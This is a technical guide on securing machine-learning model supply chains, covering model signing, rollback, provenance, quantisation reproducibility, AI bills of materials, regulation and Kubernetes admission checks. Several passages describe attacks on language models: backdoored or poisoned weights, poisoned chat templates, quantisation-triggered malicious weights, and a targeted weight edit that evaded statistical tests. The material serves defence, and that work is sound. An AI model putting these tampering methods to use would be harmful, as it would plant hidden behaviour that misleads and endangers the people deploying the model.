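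Hugging Face had no built-in signing feature in late 2025, according to ralphbean, although publishers can upload a `model.sig` like any other file. Maruseac described signature checks in PyTorch and other frameworks as a future step. A server that loads a signed model therefore doesn't check the signature unless the team sets up that check.

The team's 14 GB model comes from a public hub and probably has no signature. The team can sign its own copy after reviewing it. That signature doesn't show who made the model, but it lets the cluster distinguish a reviewed model from one that an employee copied into the object store without review.

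### When a valid signature misleads

A signature covers only the files in its list. The tool lets a publisher leave files out when signing, and since version 1.1.0 it records those omissions in the signature and can skip the same files during verification. If the publisher signed only `model.safetensors`, an attacker could rewrite the chat template and the signature would still verify. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that templates and configuration files often remain unprotected when developers sign the weights.

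A separate option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, accepts files in the folder that are not on the list, which leaves the same gap as `sha256sum --check`. The team should leave this option off, read the signed list once, and require every file the loader might open to be on it. If the server uses a reviewed template from somewhere else, the team has to protect that file with its own manifest.

An attacker can also replay an old signed version, which is called a rollback. For example, a publisher might sign version 1.0, find a dangerous line in its custom code, and sign a corrected version 1.1. If an insider then puts version 1.0 and its original signature back into the object store, the old version will still pass verification because its signature doesn't mark it as obsolete. The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates, prevents rollback with signed version numbers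 and expiry dates. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own trusted keys, but OMS has no equivalent for models. A team can block this rollback by pinning the root digest of version 1.1 rather than accepting anything the publisher has signed.

An attacker who takes over a signing identity can produce signatures that look normal. Sigstore makes this harder by leaving no long-lived key to steal, but the attacker may not need one. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, observes that if a registry signs whatever an account uploads, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. An attacker who controls an automated release workflow also controls the workflow's signing identity.

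Sigstore's log reveals when a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, but only to a publisher that watches the log for its own identity. It does not prevent the release, although Sigstore's developers expect it to. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned a single stolen token into permanent signing access. Short-lived certificates limit the damage only as long as the software enforcing them works.

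Finally, the publisher itself may be hostile, or an intruder may already be inside its systems. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed the result as usual. CoSAI cites this attack as a case of leaked keys, but it is a better example of an intruder inside the publisher's systems. The fake OpenAI repository `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could also have had a valid signature from Open-OSS. Verification would have exposed it only to users who had specified in advance that the signer must be OpenAI.

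### Provenance and the SLSA levels

An OMS signature ties an identity to a set of files. A provenance attestation also describes the process and inputs that produced them. Both use the in-toto statement format, with different predicates, so the same tools can sign and check them.

The best-known format comes from SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its subject is the finished artifact, `builder.id` identifies the system that made it, and `resolvedDependencies` lists the inputs. For a fine-tuned model, those inputs would be the digests of the base model and the dataset, and the commit of the training code. SLSA also defines levels of trust in the record:

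| Build level | Requirement | What it means for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | The inputs are on record, but the publisher could have written anything |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Nobody can alter the record afterwards without breaking the signature |
| 3 | The service also isolates each run and keeps its signing key out of the run's reach | The training script can't forge its own record |

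Level 3 is difficult for large models because the training cluster has to act as the isolated build service. The signing project's 2024 demonstrations used GitHub's build service and Google Cloud, which suit small models better than training runs on thousands of processors.

Provenance is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned examples in a dataset, a company with good records can identify every model trained on it. But the list of inputs may be incomplete, since SLSA provenance lists dependencies only "if known". An outsider usually can't check the record by repeating the training, because training is expensive and parallel arithmetic on graphics processors rarely gives identical results twice.

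CoSAI adds a third kind of claim, about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. Other parties can sign such claims later, and a company's security team can add its own. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* proposes keeping all these statements independent of the model's signature, so that adding one doesn't invalidate the signature. However, somebody can also delete an unfavourable test result without breaking the signature. A team that relies on a particular attestation therefore has to refuse models that lack it.

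The developers want version 2 of OMS to hold all of a model's attestations in one file. One of Maruseac's examples is an attestation that model B is a quantisation of model A, a relationship that today's signatures don't record.

### Why a signature doesn't survive quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At roughly 4 to 5 bits per weight instead of 16, the team's 14 GB model would shrink to about 4 GB and run on a good laptop. The company that trained a model often publishes only the full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF files that many people run. The bytes in these GGUF files differ from those in the company's files, so the original signature can't verify them.

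Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could check a quantised file by making it again. They write the process as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *Q* is the finished file and *T* is the quantisation program. The other symbols stand for its inputs:

| Symbol | Input |
|---|---|
| *W* | The full-precision weights |
| *θ* | The recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor |
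| *C* | Calibration data, called an imatrix, which shows how much each weight matters |
| *M* | The tokenizer, chat template and other metadata |
| *E* | The environment: the program's version, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings |

Researchers defined the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of examined files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit from the published information. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two without weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one file and searched the model card. The rate was 0 out of 198.

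Someone might still be able to rebuild the files. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a file could pass that part of the test only if its model card supplied the details. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program that usually makes these files, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. The weights and calibration data were more widely available. Under the looser of the paper's two rules, an outsider could obtain both for 148 of the repositories (75%).

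### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The environment matters because of how the program chooses its numbers. It divides the weights into small blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

That search repeatedly calculates expressions of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one step and round once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, but when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference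 can change which one the search picks, and that changes the codes in the block.

The compiler decides whether to combine the steps. In Liu and Tsai's tests, it did so on an Apple computer with an ARM processor but not on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. The two machines produced different files for three of the four quantisation types tested. Compiling with `-ffp-contract=off`, which prevents the compiler from combining the steps, made the files match for all four types.

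The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06% in the one model tested, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Another developer had already reported the problem and proposed the setting for llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each repository included the full-precision weights and the imatrix, and its model card listed the llama.cpp release. They compared only the weights because the metadata contains file paths from the publisher's computer.

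| Files | Number | Rebuilt from the card's information | Rebuilt with the exact recipe, x86 | Rebuilt with the exact recipe and the compiler setting, ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4-bit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The card's label, such as `Q4_K_M`, didn't fully specify the recipe, because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The researchers copied the missing details from the finished file's header. On x86 they only had to add the recipe, because the default build already rounds separately. The two extra failures on ARM were harmless, because one tensor in each file contained blocks of zeros that the processors encoded differently.

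The file that failed everywhere came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor it is compiled on. The researchers tried six configurations but never found the publisher's environment. The best configuration matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

They also tried to recreate one model's imatrix from the text that its publisher had used. None of the imatrix's 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact imatrix and its digest, not just name the source text.

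The trial shows that rebuilding can work for recent files, but its result of seven out of eight doesn't represent the hub as a whole, because all four repositories came from the same unusually open publisher. The researchers later rebuilt both files of an IBM Granite model, but the same publisher had made those files too.

### What a quantiser's signature proves

A volunteer's signature on a quantised file proves that the file came from the holder of the signing key or account. It doesn't prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original model, since a dishonest volunteer can add a backdoor before signing.

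Comparing the file with an approximate rebuild doesn't rule out tampering. If the verifier doesn't know the build environment, normal differences between builds could hide about two million small, scattered edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. A targeted attack needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for one word and made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the change. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

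*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, proposes that the quantiser sign the digests of the original weights, the quantised file and the program, along with the error in each layer. Verifiers would reject unusually large errors, but a targeted edit can keep the error small.

Liu and Tsai want the quantiser to sign a list of all inputs, including the recipe, the imatrix's digest and the build settings. Independent volunteers would then rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat the work. This would expose any change to the weights during quantisation, provided honest rebuilds always produce the same bytes.

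Rebuilding a model file can't reveal that an input was malicious. The trial took the chat template from the published file, so a poisoned template would go undetected. In an attack called Mind the Gap, the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantises them, so even a faithful rebuild reproduces the harmful model exactly.

If the team wants a smaller model, its safest course is to verify the full-precision weights and quantise them itself. It then doesn't have to trust a volunteer's quantised copy, and it can record the program version, settings and imatrix. It still has to test its own quantised copy separately, because tests of the original wouldn't reveal an attack like the one in Mind the Gap.

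## Bills of materials: recording what a deployment contains

The team's manifest and signature cover the model's files but not the software that loads them. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a loading library, the team has to find every service that uses an affected version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. If the team keeps an SBOM for each service in a database, it can find those services with a search.

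### What an AI bill of materials adds

An SBOM lists each component's name, version, producer and licence, often with a digest, and records which components depend on which others. The components a program uses directly are its top-level dependencies, and those they need in turn are its transitive dependencies. A model server might have vLLM as a top-level dependency and PyTorch as a transitive one, because vLLM needs PyTorch.

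An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) also covers the model and the materials its makers used:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Base model | Finding fine-tuned or quantised copies of a model with a known backdoor |
| Datasets | Finding models trained on data that later proves to be poisoned |
| File digests | Finding exact copies of a malicious file |
| File format | Finding services that still load pickle |
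| Licence | Checking that the company may use the model |
| Loading libraries and their versions | Finding services exposed to a flaw in a loader |

A publisher can supply every entry except the last, the loading library, because each user chooses their own. An AI-BOM generated from a Hugging Face repository therefore describes the repository, not a deployment. The team has to combine it with an SBOM of the container image that holds the serving software.

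### CycloneDX and SPDX compared

According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from the software-security foundation OWASP and has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and its version 3.0 added a set of fields called the AI profile.

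| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Component of type `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` |
| Digest | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Base model | Ancestors listed under `pedigree` | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Training data | `datasets` in the model card | `trainedOn` relationship |
| Serialisation format | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Loading library | Ordinary component, linked under `dependencies` | Ordinary package, linked by `dependsOn` |
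| Known flaws | `vulnerabilities` | Separate security profile |
| Signature | Optional field in the file | Usually a separate file |

The differences matter little for security, so the team can choose the format that its vulnerability scanner reads. In either format, the team has to define its own label to distinguish pickle from safetensors. It should also check the version, because GitHub's built-in generator exports SPDX 2.3, which has no AI profile.

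None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires a digest of the calibration data, so a team that quantises its own model has to add that entry itself.

### An entry for the 14 GB model

The following CycloneDX record describes the model in the team's `support-chat` service. It uses the invented, shortened digests from the team's manifest and lists two of the four files.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
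  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "chat-7b",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e60b2d91"}],
      "properties": [{"name": "team:format", "value": "safetensors"}],
      "components": [
        {"type": "file", "name": "model.safetensors",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c83e10d5"}]},
        {"type": "file", "name": "chat_template.jinja",
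         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d0c7e2"}]}
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "transformers",
      "version": "5.2.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/transformers@5.2.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

The model's digest is the digest of its manifest. The record also needs each file's digest, because security reports usually identify a malicious file by its digest, and nobody outside the company has seen the team's manifest. The `purl` is a package URL, a standard name that vulnerability databases use to identify a package. A full record would also list the service's name, the base model, the licence, the container image's digest and every other library in the image.

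### Two searches after an incident

Suppose the company runs four services and keeps such a record for each:

| Service | Digest of the weights | Format | Transformers | `kernels` package | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `support-chat` | `c83e10d5` | safetensors | 5.2.0 | Yes | 2.10.0 |
| `summaries` | `c83e10d5` | safetensors | 5.3.0 | Yes | 2.10.0 |
| `search` | `7a10e4b8` | safetensors | 5.1.0 | No | 2.9.1 |
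| `speech` | `90c2f5d1` | pickle | None | No | 2.9.1 |

In one incident, a researcher reports a backdoor in the weights file with digest `c83e10d5`. A search for that digest returns `support-chat` and `summaries`, and the team can stop both within minutes. The search misses quantised copies of the model, which the team would have to find through the base-model entries.

In another incident, a security company discloses the June Transformers flaw (CVE-2026-4372), which an attacker exploits through a field in `config.json`. The team searches for versions before 5.3.0 and finds them in `support-chat` and `search`. The team should update `support-chat` first, because that service has the `kernels` package, and then `search`, in case OSV's wider range of affected versions is correct.

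A digest search can't find these two services because the flaw is in the library. Every model file still matches its recorded digest, and the announcement of the flaw may not list any files. An attacker can also make any number of files that exploit the flaw, each with a different digest. The version search finds the exposed services before any of them has loaded such a file.

Such a flaw poses less immediate danger to a service that loads only a reviewed and pinned model. But a reviewer who read `config.json` before June had no reason to look for that field, and the next model might contain it.

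The format entry helps set priorities. A search for PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, which have the second flaw in the weights-only unpickler, returns `search` and `speech`. Only `speech` loads a pickle file, so it comes first.

The search tool must compare versions as numbers. In alphabetical order 5.10.0 comes before 5.9.0, so a plain text search for versions below 5.10.0 would miss a server that runs 5.9.0.

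### How complete AI-BOMs are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AI-BOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's generator, which collects information from a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and none was above 68.7.

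| Field | Share of AI-BOMs with the field |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score overstates how informative the records are. Twenty of the 100 points are for fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which every file had and which contain no information about the model. Nearly every file also had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

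The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 files, although many model cards discuss these subjects. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Publishers' habits also matter, because 18,667 of the models (19%) had no recorded licence, dataset or paper.

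None of the fields in the study is a file digest or the version of a loading library, so even the documentation of a model with the highest score could be useless for both of the team's searches. The study measures how well publishers document their models, which helps with questions about licences and training data but not with finding a vulnerable server.

### How accurate the software list is

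The version search relies on the inventory's list of ordinary software, which tools often get wrong too. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared the output of SBOM tools with a reference list of real projects' dependencies. Every tool found fewer than 58.5% of the dependencies and was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. If an inventory omits more than four in ten dependencies, a search that returns no services is weak evidence that none is affected. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies of generated inventories have found accuracy problems.

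*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared four SBOM generators on 10,000 popular GitHub projects. None of GitHub's own SBOMs met the full US minimum requirements of 2021, because they lacked suppliers' names. Missing versions are a more serious problem for the team's search, because the accuracy of vulnerability detection depended on having an exact version. Two widely used tools, Syft and Trivy, often listed components without one.

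The versions are missing partly because the tools were reading source code. A project's source code may specify `transformers>=5.0`, which doesn't show whether a particular server has 5.2.0 or 5.3.0. Syft and Trivy can also scan a finished container image, where Python's installer has recorded the exact version of each package. The team should therefore generate its SBOM from the image it deploys.

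Even an image scan can miss a loader. For example, the package llama-cpp-python includes a compiled copy of llama.cpp, so a search for "llama.cpp" may find nothing. A start-up script may also install packages after the scan.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to reduce such gaps by watching a program as it runs. The tool lists the installed packages, records which modules and models the program loads, and looks up each dependency in two vulnerability databases. In a simulated research environment on Kubernetes, 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct. However, the test used only one cancer-prediction workflow, and the figure doesn't account for vulnerabilities the tool missed. Recording what a program loads is still a promising way to find libraries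 that a package list omits.

### What official guidance asks for

CISA has said since 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Two non-binding documents provided the details in 2026.

In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 elements in seven groups, including the model's digest, its predecessor models, its datasets, and the frameworks and runtime environments that run it. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

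The G7 list has two gaps for the team's purposes. It has no element for a model's file format, so a record could meet the guidance without showing that the model uses pickle. It also accepts a digest of the weights alone, which would not cover the configuration or chat template.

In July CISA and 17 partner agencies worldwide updated the minimum requirements for SBOMs for all software. An SBOM should now include each component's digest and licence, the SBOM author's signature, and the stage at which the SBOM was generated, such as before or after the build. It should cover transitive dependencies at every level and state when information is unknown.

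The update adds nothing specific to AI and lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could reasonably treat a safetensors file as data and omit it. A team that buys an AI product should therefore ask for the G7 elements as well as CISA's, and add the format and digest of every file to the contract.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". The clause doesn't mention models or datasets.

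This legal minimum could omit the library that the version search is meant to find. A manufacturer whose product uses vLLM could list vLLM and leave out PyTorch, which contained both flaws in the weights-only unpickler. The law also lets manufacturers decide whether to show the SBOM to customers, so a buyer who wants one should ask for it in the contract.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
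| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the SBOM |

The reporting duty is in force as of December 2026, but the SBOM duty is a year away. The reporting duty also covers products on the market before December 2027. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 24 hours, which would be hard to meet without an inventory of what each product contains.

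The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July. The guidance isn't binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it. The Commission has also drafted an amendment that would delay the 2026 deadlines for the supporting technical standards by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* still gives 11 December 2027 for full application.

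CADE's *ENISA report finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across Europe* summarises a survey from the end of 2025 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Of the organisations surveyed, 78% had started to implement SBOMs, but 44% were still running pilots or had only limited deployments.

The SBOM duty applies to manufacturers, so it probably covers a company that sells a product containing the model server, but not a team that only runs a model inside its own company.

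### From an inventory to refusal and recall

An inventory doesn't block anything by itself. A pod with a malicious model starts normally even if its AI-BOM lists the file, and the studies of generated inventories show that the list may be wrong. The G7 group says an AI-BOM alone is "not sufficient" and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

An admission rule can still reject a service that has no inventory or whose inventory lists a loader version with a known flaw. To make the inventory reliable enough for this, the team should generate it during the build, from the finished image, so that it lists the installed versions. Signing it prevents an insider from changing a listed version from 5.2.0 to 5.3.0 undetected. The inventory should also contain the digests of the image and the model's manifest, so that nobody can attach it to a different deployment.

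Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed AI-BOM while a model trains. The AI-BOM includes digests and details of the environment.

A signature can show that an SBOM is unchanged, but not that it is accurate and complete. CISA distinguishes the two, and its minimum elements cover only the first. The team can check accuracy by scanning the same image with a second tool and investigating every difference. An SBOM also doesn't prove where a component came from. McCann notes that it lists what an artifact contains but not which registry distributed it.

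The stronger argument for keeping an inventory is that it helps the team recall a flawed model after deployment, because no earlier check can catch a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. The team should keep records of past deployments as well as current ones. If a model turns out to contain code that steals credentials, the team has to replace the passwords and keys of every service that ever loaded it, including services that switched to another model months ago.

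## Where a Kubernetes cluster can check a model before serving it

A manifest, signature or SBOM protects a cluster only if some component compares it with what is about to run. In Kubernetes, this is usually an admission controller, which can reject or change a workload request before the cluster stores and schedules it. Admission controllers work well for container images, but they can't check the team's 14 GB model in the same way because the model arrives after the admission decision.

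### From the request to a running server

The team's `support-chat` service starts in six steps:

1. An engineer submits an InferenceService, KServe's description of a model to serve, with the address `s3://models/chat-7b/`. KServe creates a Deployment from it, the Kubernetes object that keeps a given number of identical pods running.
2. The Deployment leads to a request for a pod. The API server, which receives all requests to the cluster, checks permissions and calls the mutating admission controllers, which can change the request. One of them belongs to KServe and adds the storage initializer.
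3. The API server calls the validating admission controllers, which can only accept or refuse the result. If they accept it, the API server stores the pod.
4. The scheduler assigns the pod to a machine.
5. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on that machine, arranges the download of the container images and starts the storage initializer, which downloads the model.
6. The initializer exits, and the model server starts and loads the files.

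The container image also arrives in step 5, but an admission controller can verify it in step 3 if the pod names it by digest. The controller fetches the signature for that digest from the container registry and checks who signed it before accepting the pod. It doesn't need the image's contents, because the container runtime (the software that downloads images and runs containers) later accepts only content that matches the digest.

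The pod contains only a mutable reference to the model, passed as an argument to the storage initializer. Kliukovkin notes that admission controllers can read this reference but don't observe the download.

An admission controller could look up the files' current digests and write them into the pod, but that would help only if the program downloading the files checked them against those digests. The controller couldn't download the model and hash it in time. Most admission controllers are webhooks, separate programs that the API server calls over the network, and Kubernetes gives a webhook at most 30 seconds to answer. The team's model takes over two minutes to download. Even if the controller had time, the storage initializer would download the files again, and somebody could change them between the two downloads.

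### Four delivery paths in KServe

In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin compares four ways for KServe to deliver a model. Three require packaging the model as an OCI image, the standard format for container images, and storing it in a container registry.

| Path | Address prefix | What downloads the model | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can admission tie the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
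| Object store or hub | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Registry download by the initializer | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Modelcar | `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, with a digest |
| Image volume | `oci+native://` | Container runtime, for the kubelet | Yes | Yes, with a digest |

A modelcar is a container that runs beside the model server and shares its files with the server. According to KServe's *Announcing* (2024), the release notes for version 0.14, KServe also runs the model image as an init container, so the model is on the machine before the server starts. This fixed an earlier instability, and modelcars have been a stable feature since then.

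An image volume mounts the contents of an OCI image as a read-only folder. KServe's webhook adds the model's image reference to the pod's list of volumes and leaves out the storage initializer.

Packaging alone doesn't ensure that a model is checked, as the `oci+fetch://` path shows. This path is for clusters too old to support image volumes. The model may be in the same registry, under the same digest, as one mounted through an image volume. But the storage initializer downloads it, so the reference reaches the pod only as an argument to that program. Image verifiers don't look for it there, and the runtime never compares the download with the digest.

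Kliukovkin concludes from the table that a cluster should check the reference at admission if the runtime will enforce it, and otherwise check the bytes where they arrive. This rule also applies to serving platforms other than KServe, because it depends only on which component downloads the model.

### How long each path takes

Security is only one reason to package a model. Kliukovkin measured the time from creating a pod to its first prediction, with models of 2, 14 and 140 GB. These are the sizes of language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. The table gives medians in seconds:

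| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First on the machine | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
| Image volume | Repeat | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | First on the machine | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
| Modelcar | Repeat | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Object store | First on the machine | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Object store | Repeat | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

When the image was already on the machine, a repeat start took about the same time for every model size. The largest model was ready in 11.7 seconds from an image volume but took 40.7 minutes from the object store, because the storage initializer downloads everything again for each pod. Kliukovkin reports a 208-fold difference.

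The first start was slower with a packaged model, taking about twice as long at 140 GB. The container runtime first writes the downloaded image to disk and then unpacks it into a second copy, while the storage initializer writes the files once. At 14 GB the gap was wider, partly because the object store ran on the same machine and could serve the smaller model from memory.

Kliukovkin concludes that packaging is faster wherever a machine runs more than one copy of the model over its lifetime. The figures support this at 140 GB, but not at 14 GB, the size of the team's model. Starting the 14 GB model three times on one machine takes a total of 466 seconds with an image volume and 395 seconds with the object store. The image volume's total is lower only from the fourth start, when it is 478 seconds against 523. A team that adds pods under load will reach four starts quickly, but one that runs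 a single pod for months may not.

The 208-fold difference also depends on what the server loaded. To isolate delivery, Kliukovkin padded a tiny scikit-learn model with random data, so the server never had to read most of the 140 GB. Reading all of it, as a server must for a real language model, would add some 18 minutes to either path at the test disk's speed of about 131 MB a second, and reduce the ratio to roughly three to one. Faster disks would shorten all of these times.

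The tests ran on a single virtual machine, with the registry and the object store inside the same cluster, so they did not cover slow networks, download limits at the registry or distributing one model to many machines. They also did not cover the `oci+fetch://` path or KServe's own cache for models from object stores, which can place files on selected machines in advance. Packaging would probably show a much smaller advantage with that cache turned on.

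Kliukovkin wrote both of the newer delivery paths and the proposal for a check inside the storage initializer, and so is not a neutral judge of the results. The paper discloses this, and the test programs and raw data are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

The paths also differ in disk and memory use. A packaged model stays on the machine after its pods stop, so repeat starts are fast. With an object store, each pod needs its own temporary copy, so three pods serving the 140 GB model on one machine need 420 GB of disk space. The storage initializer also ran out of memory with the largest model, and Kubernetes kept stopping it until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit.

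### Image volumes and their versions

A pod for the team's model could use an image volume like this, with the digests left out:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
  - name: model-server
    image: registry.example.com/model-server@sha256:…
    volumeMounts:
    - name: model
      mountPath: /mnt/models
      subPath: models
  volumes:
  - name: model
    image:
      reference: registry.example.com/chat-7b@sha256:…
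      pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The server image and the model image are separate, so the team can update either one alone. Each has its own digest in the pod's specification, and the runtime checks each download against its digest.

The design comes from Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), an enhancement proposal that names model weights as one of its uses. The feature took five releases to become stable:

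| Kubernetes version | Status of image volumes |
|---|---|
| 1.31 and 1.32 | Alpha, off by default, and unable to mount a subfolder |
| 1.33 and 1.34 | Beta, off by default |
| 1.35 | Beta, on by default |
| 1.36 | Stable |

Developers kept the beta version off by default because some container runtimes didn't fully support it, according to the version 1.33 announcement (Kubernetes, 2025). Version 1.36 came out on 22 April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026), so many production clusters are probably still on an older release.

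The runtime has to support the feature too. CRI-O has supported it since version 1.31 and containerd since 2.1, but KServe always mounts the subfolder `models`, and containerd can mount a subfolder only from version 2.2. If part of the cluster is too old, KServe identifies the missing capability in a warning on the InferenceService.

An unsupported image volume normally stops the pod from starting, but Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* records a test in which the container started without the volume because the runtime lacked support. The server then has an empty folder where the model should be. This is safe only if the server treats the missing model as an error rather than downloading one from a hub.

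An image volume can identify a model by tag or by digest, but only a digest ensures that every machine gets the same model. With the setting `IfNotPresent`, a machine that already has an image under a tag uses its stored copy, while a new machine downloads the image the tag currently points to. With `Always`, the kubelet checks for a newer image each time it starts a pod.

A digest in the specification also helps a team identify the model after an incident. Kubernetes reports the digest of each container image in a running pod's status, but *KEP-5365* (2025) notes that it did not do so for image volumes, so a team that used a tag couldn't tell from the status which model a pod had loaded. Version 1.36 added a field for this digest as an alpha feature. In September 2026, the Kubernetes developers scheduled the beta release for version 1.38, with the field on by default.

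### What Kyverno and the Sigstore policy controller read today

*KEP-4639* warned that existing admission controllers would need changes. Before the change it proposed, every image in a pod belonged to a container, so a tool could find them all by reading the list of containers. A tool that still works this way will verify the model server's image and accept the pod without checking the model.

Kyverno is a general-purpose admission controller for company rules. According to Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, Kyverno automatically extracts images from pods and pod templates. For other kinds of object, a policy can include an expression specifying where to find an image reference.

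Sigstore's policy controller mainly checks signatures. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, its policies can select pods and six kinds of object that create them, such as Deployments and Jobs. An InferenceService isn't among them, so the controller has to check the pods that KServe creates. A policy can also read the rest of the pod's specification, so it could refuse an image volume whose reference lacks a digest. That would check only how the reference is written, not whether anyone signed the model.

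Kliukovkin reports that both tools need custom configuration to extract image-volume references, and calls this a gap in configuration rather than architecture. That seems fair, since the reference is in the pod and the runtime will enforce its digest. But a policy that doesn't cover the model image produces no error. A team should test the policy by submitting a pod with a signed server image and an unsigned model image, and rely on it only if the cluster refuses the pod.

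Other security products have the same gap. Red Hat's security product for clusters classified image volumes as "unknown", according to the company's feature request *Add RHACS Support for Detecting and Scanning OCI Image Volumes (OpenShift 4.20)*.

A modelcar is easier to verify with today's tools than an image volume because its image belongs to a container. But it takes about four seconds longer to start, and a container made from the model image keeps running in the pod. KServe uses a shell from that image to set up the shared folder, so a hostile modelcar image can run its own program, while nothing in an image volume runs by itself. This difference is small for a reviewed and signed image but matters for a ready-made modelcar from an unknown source.

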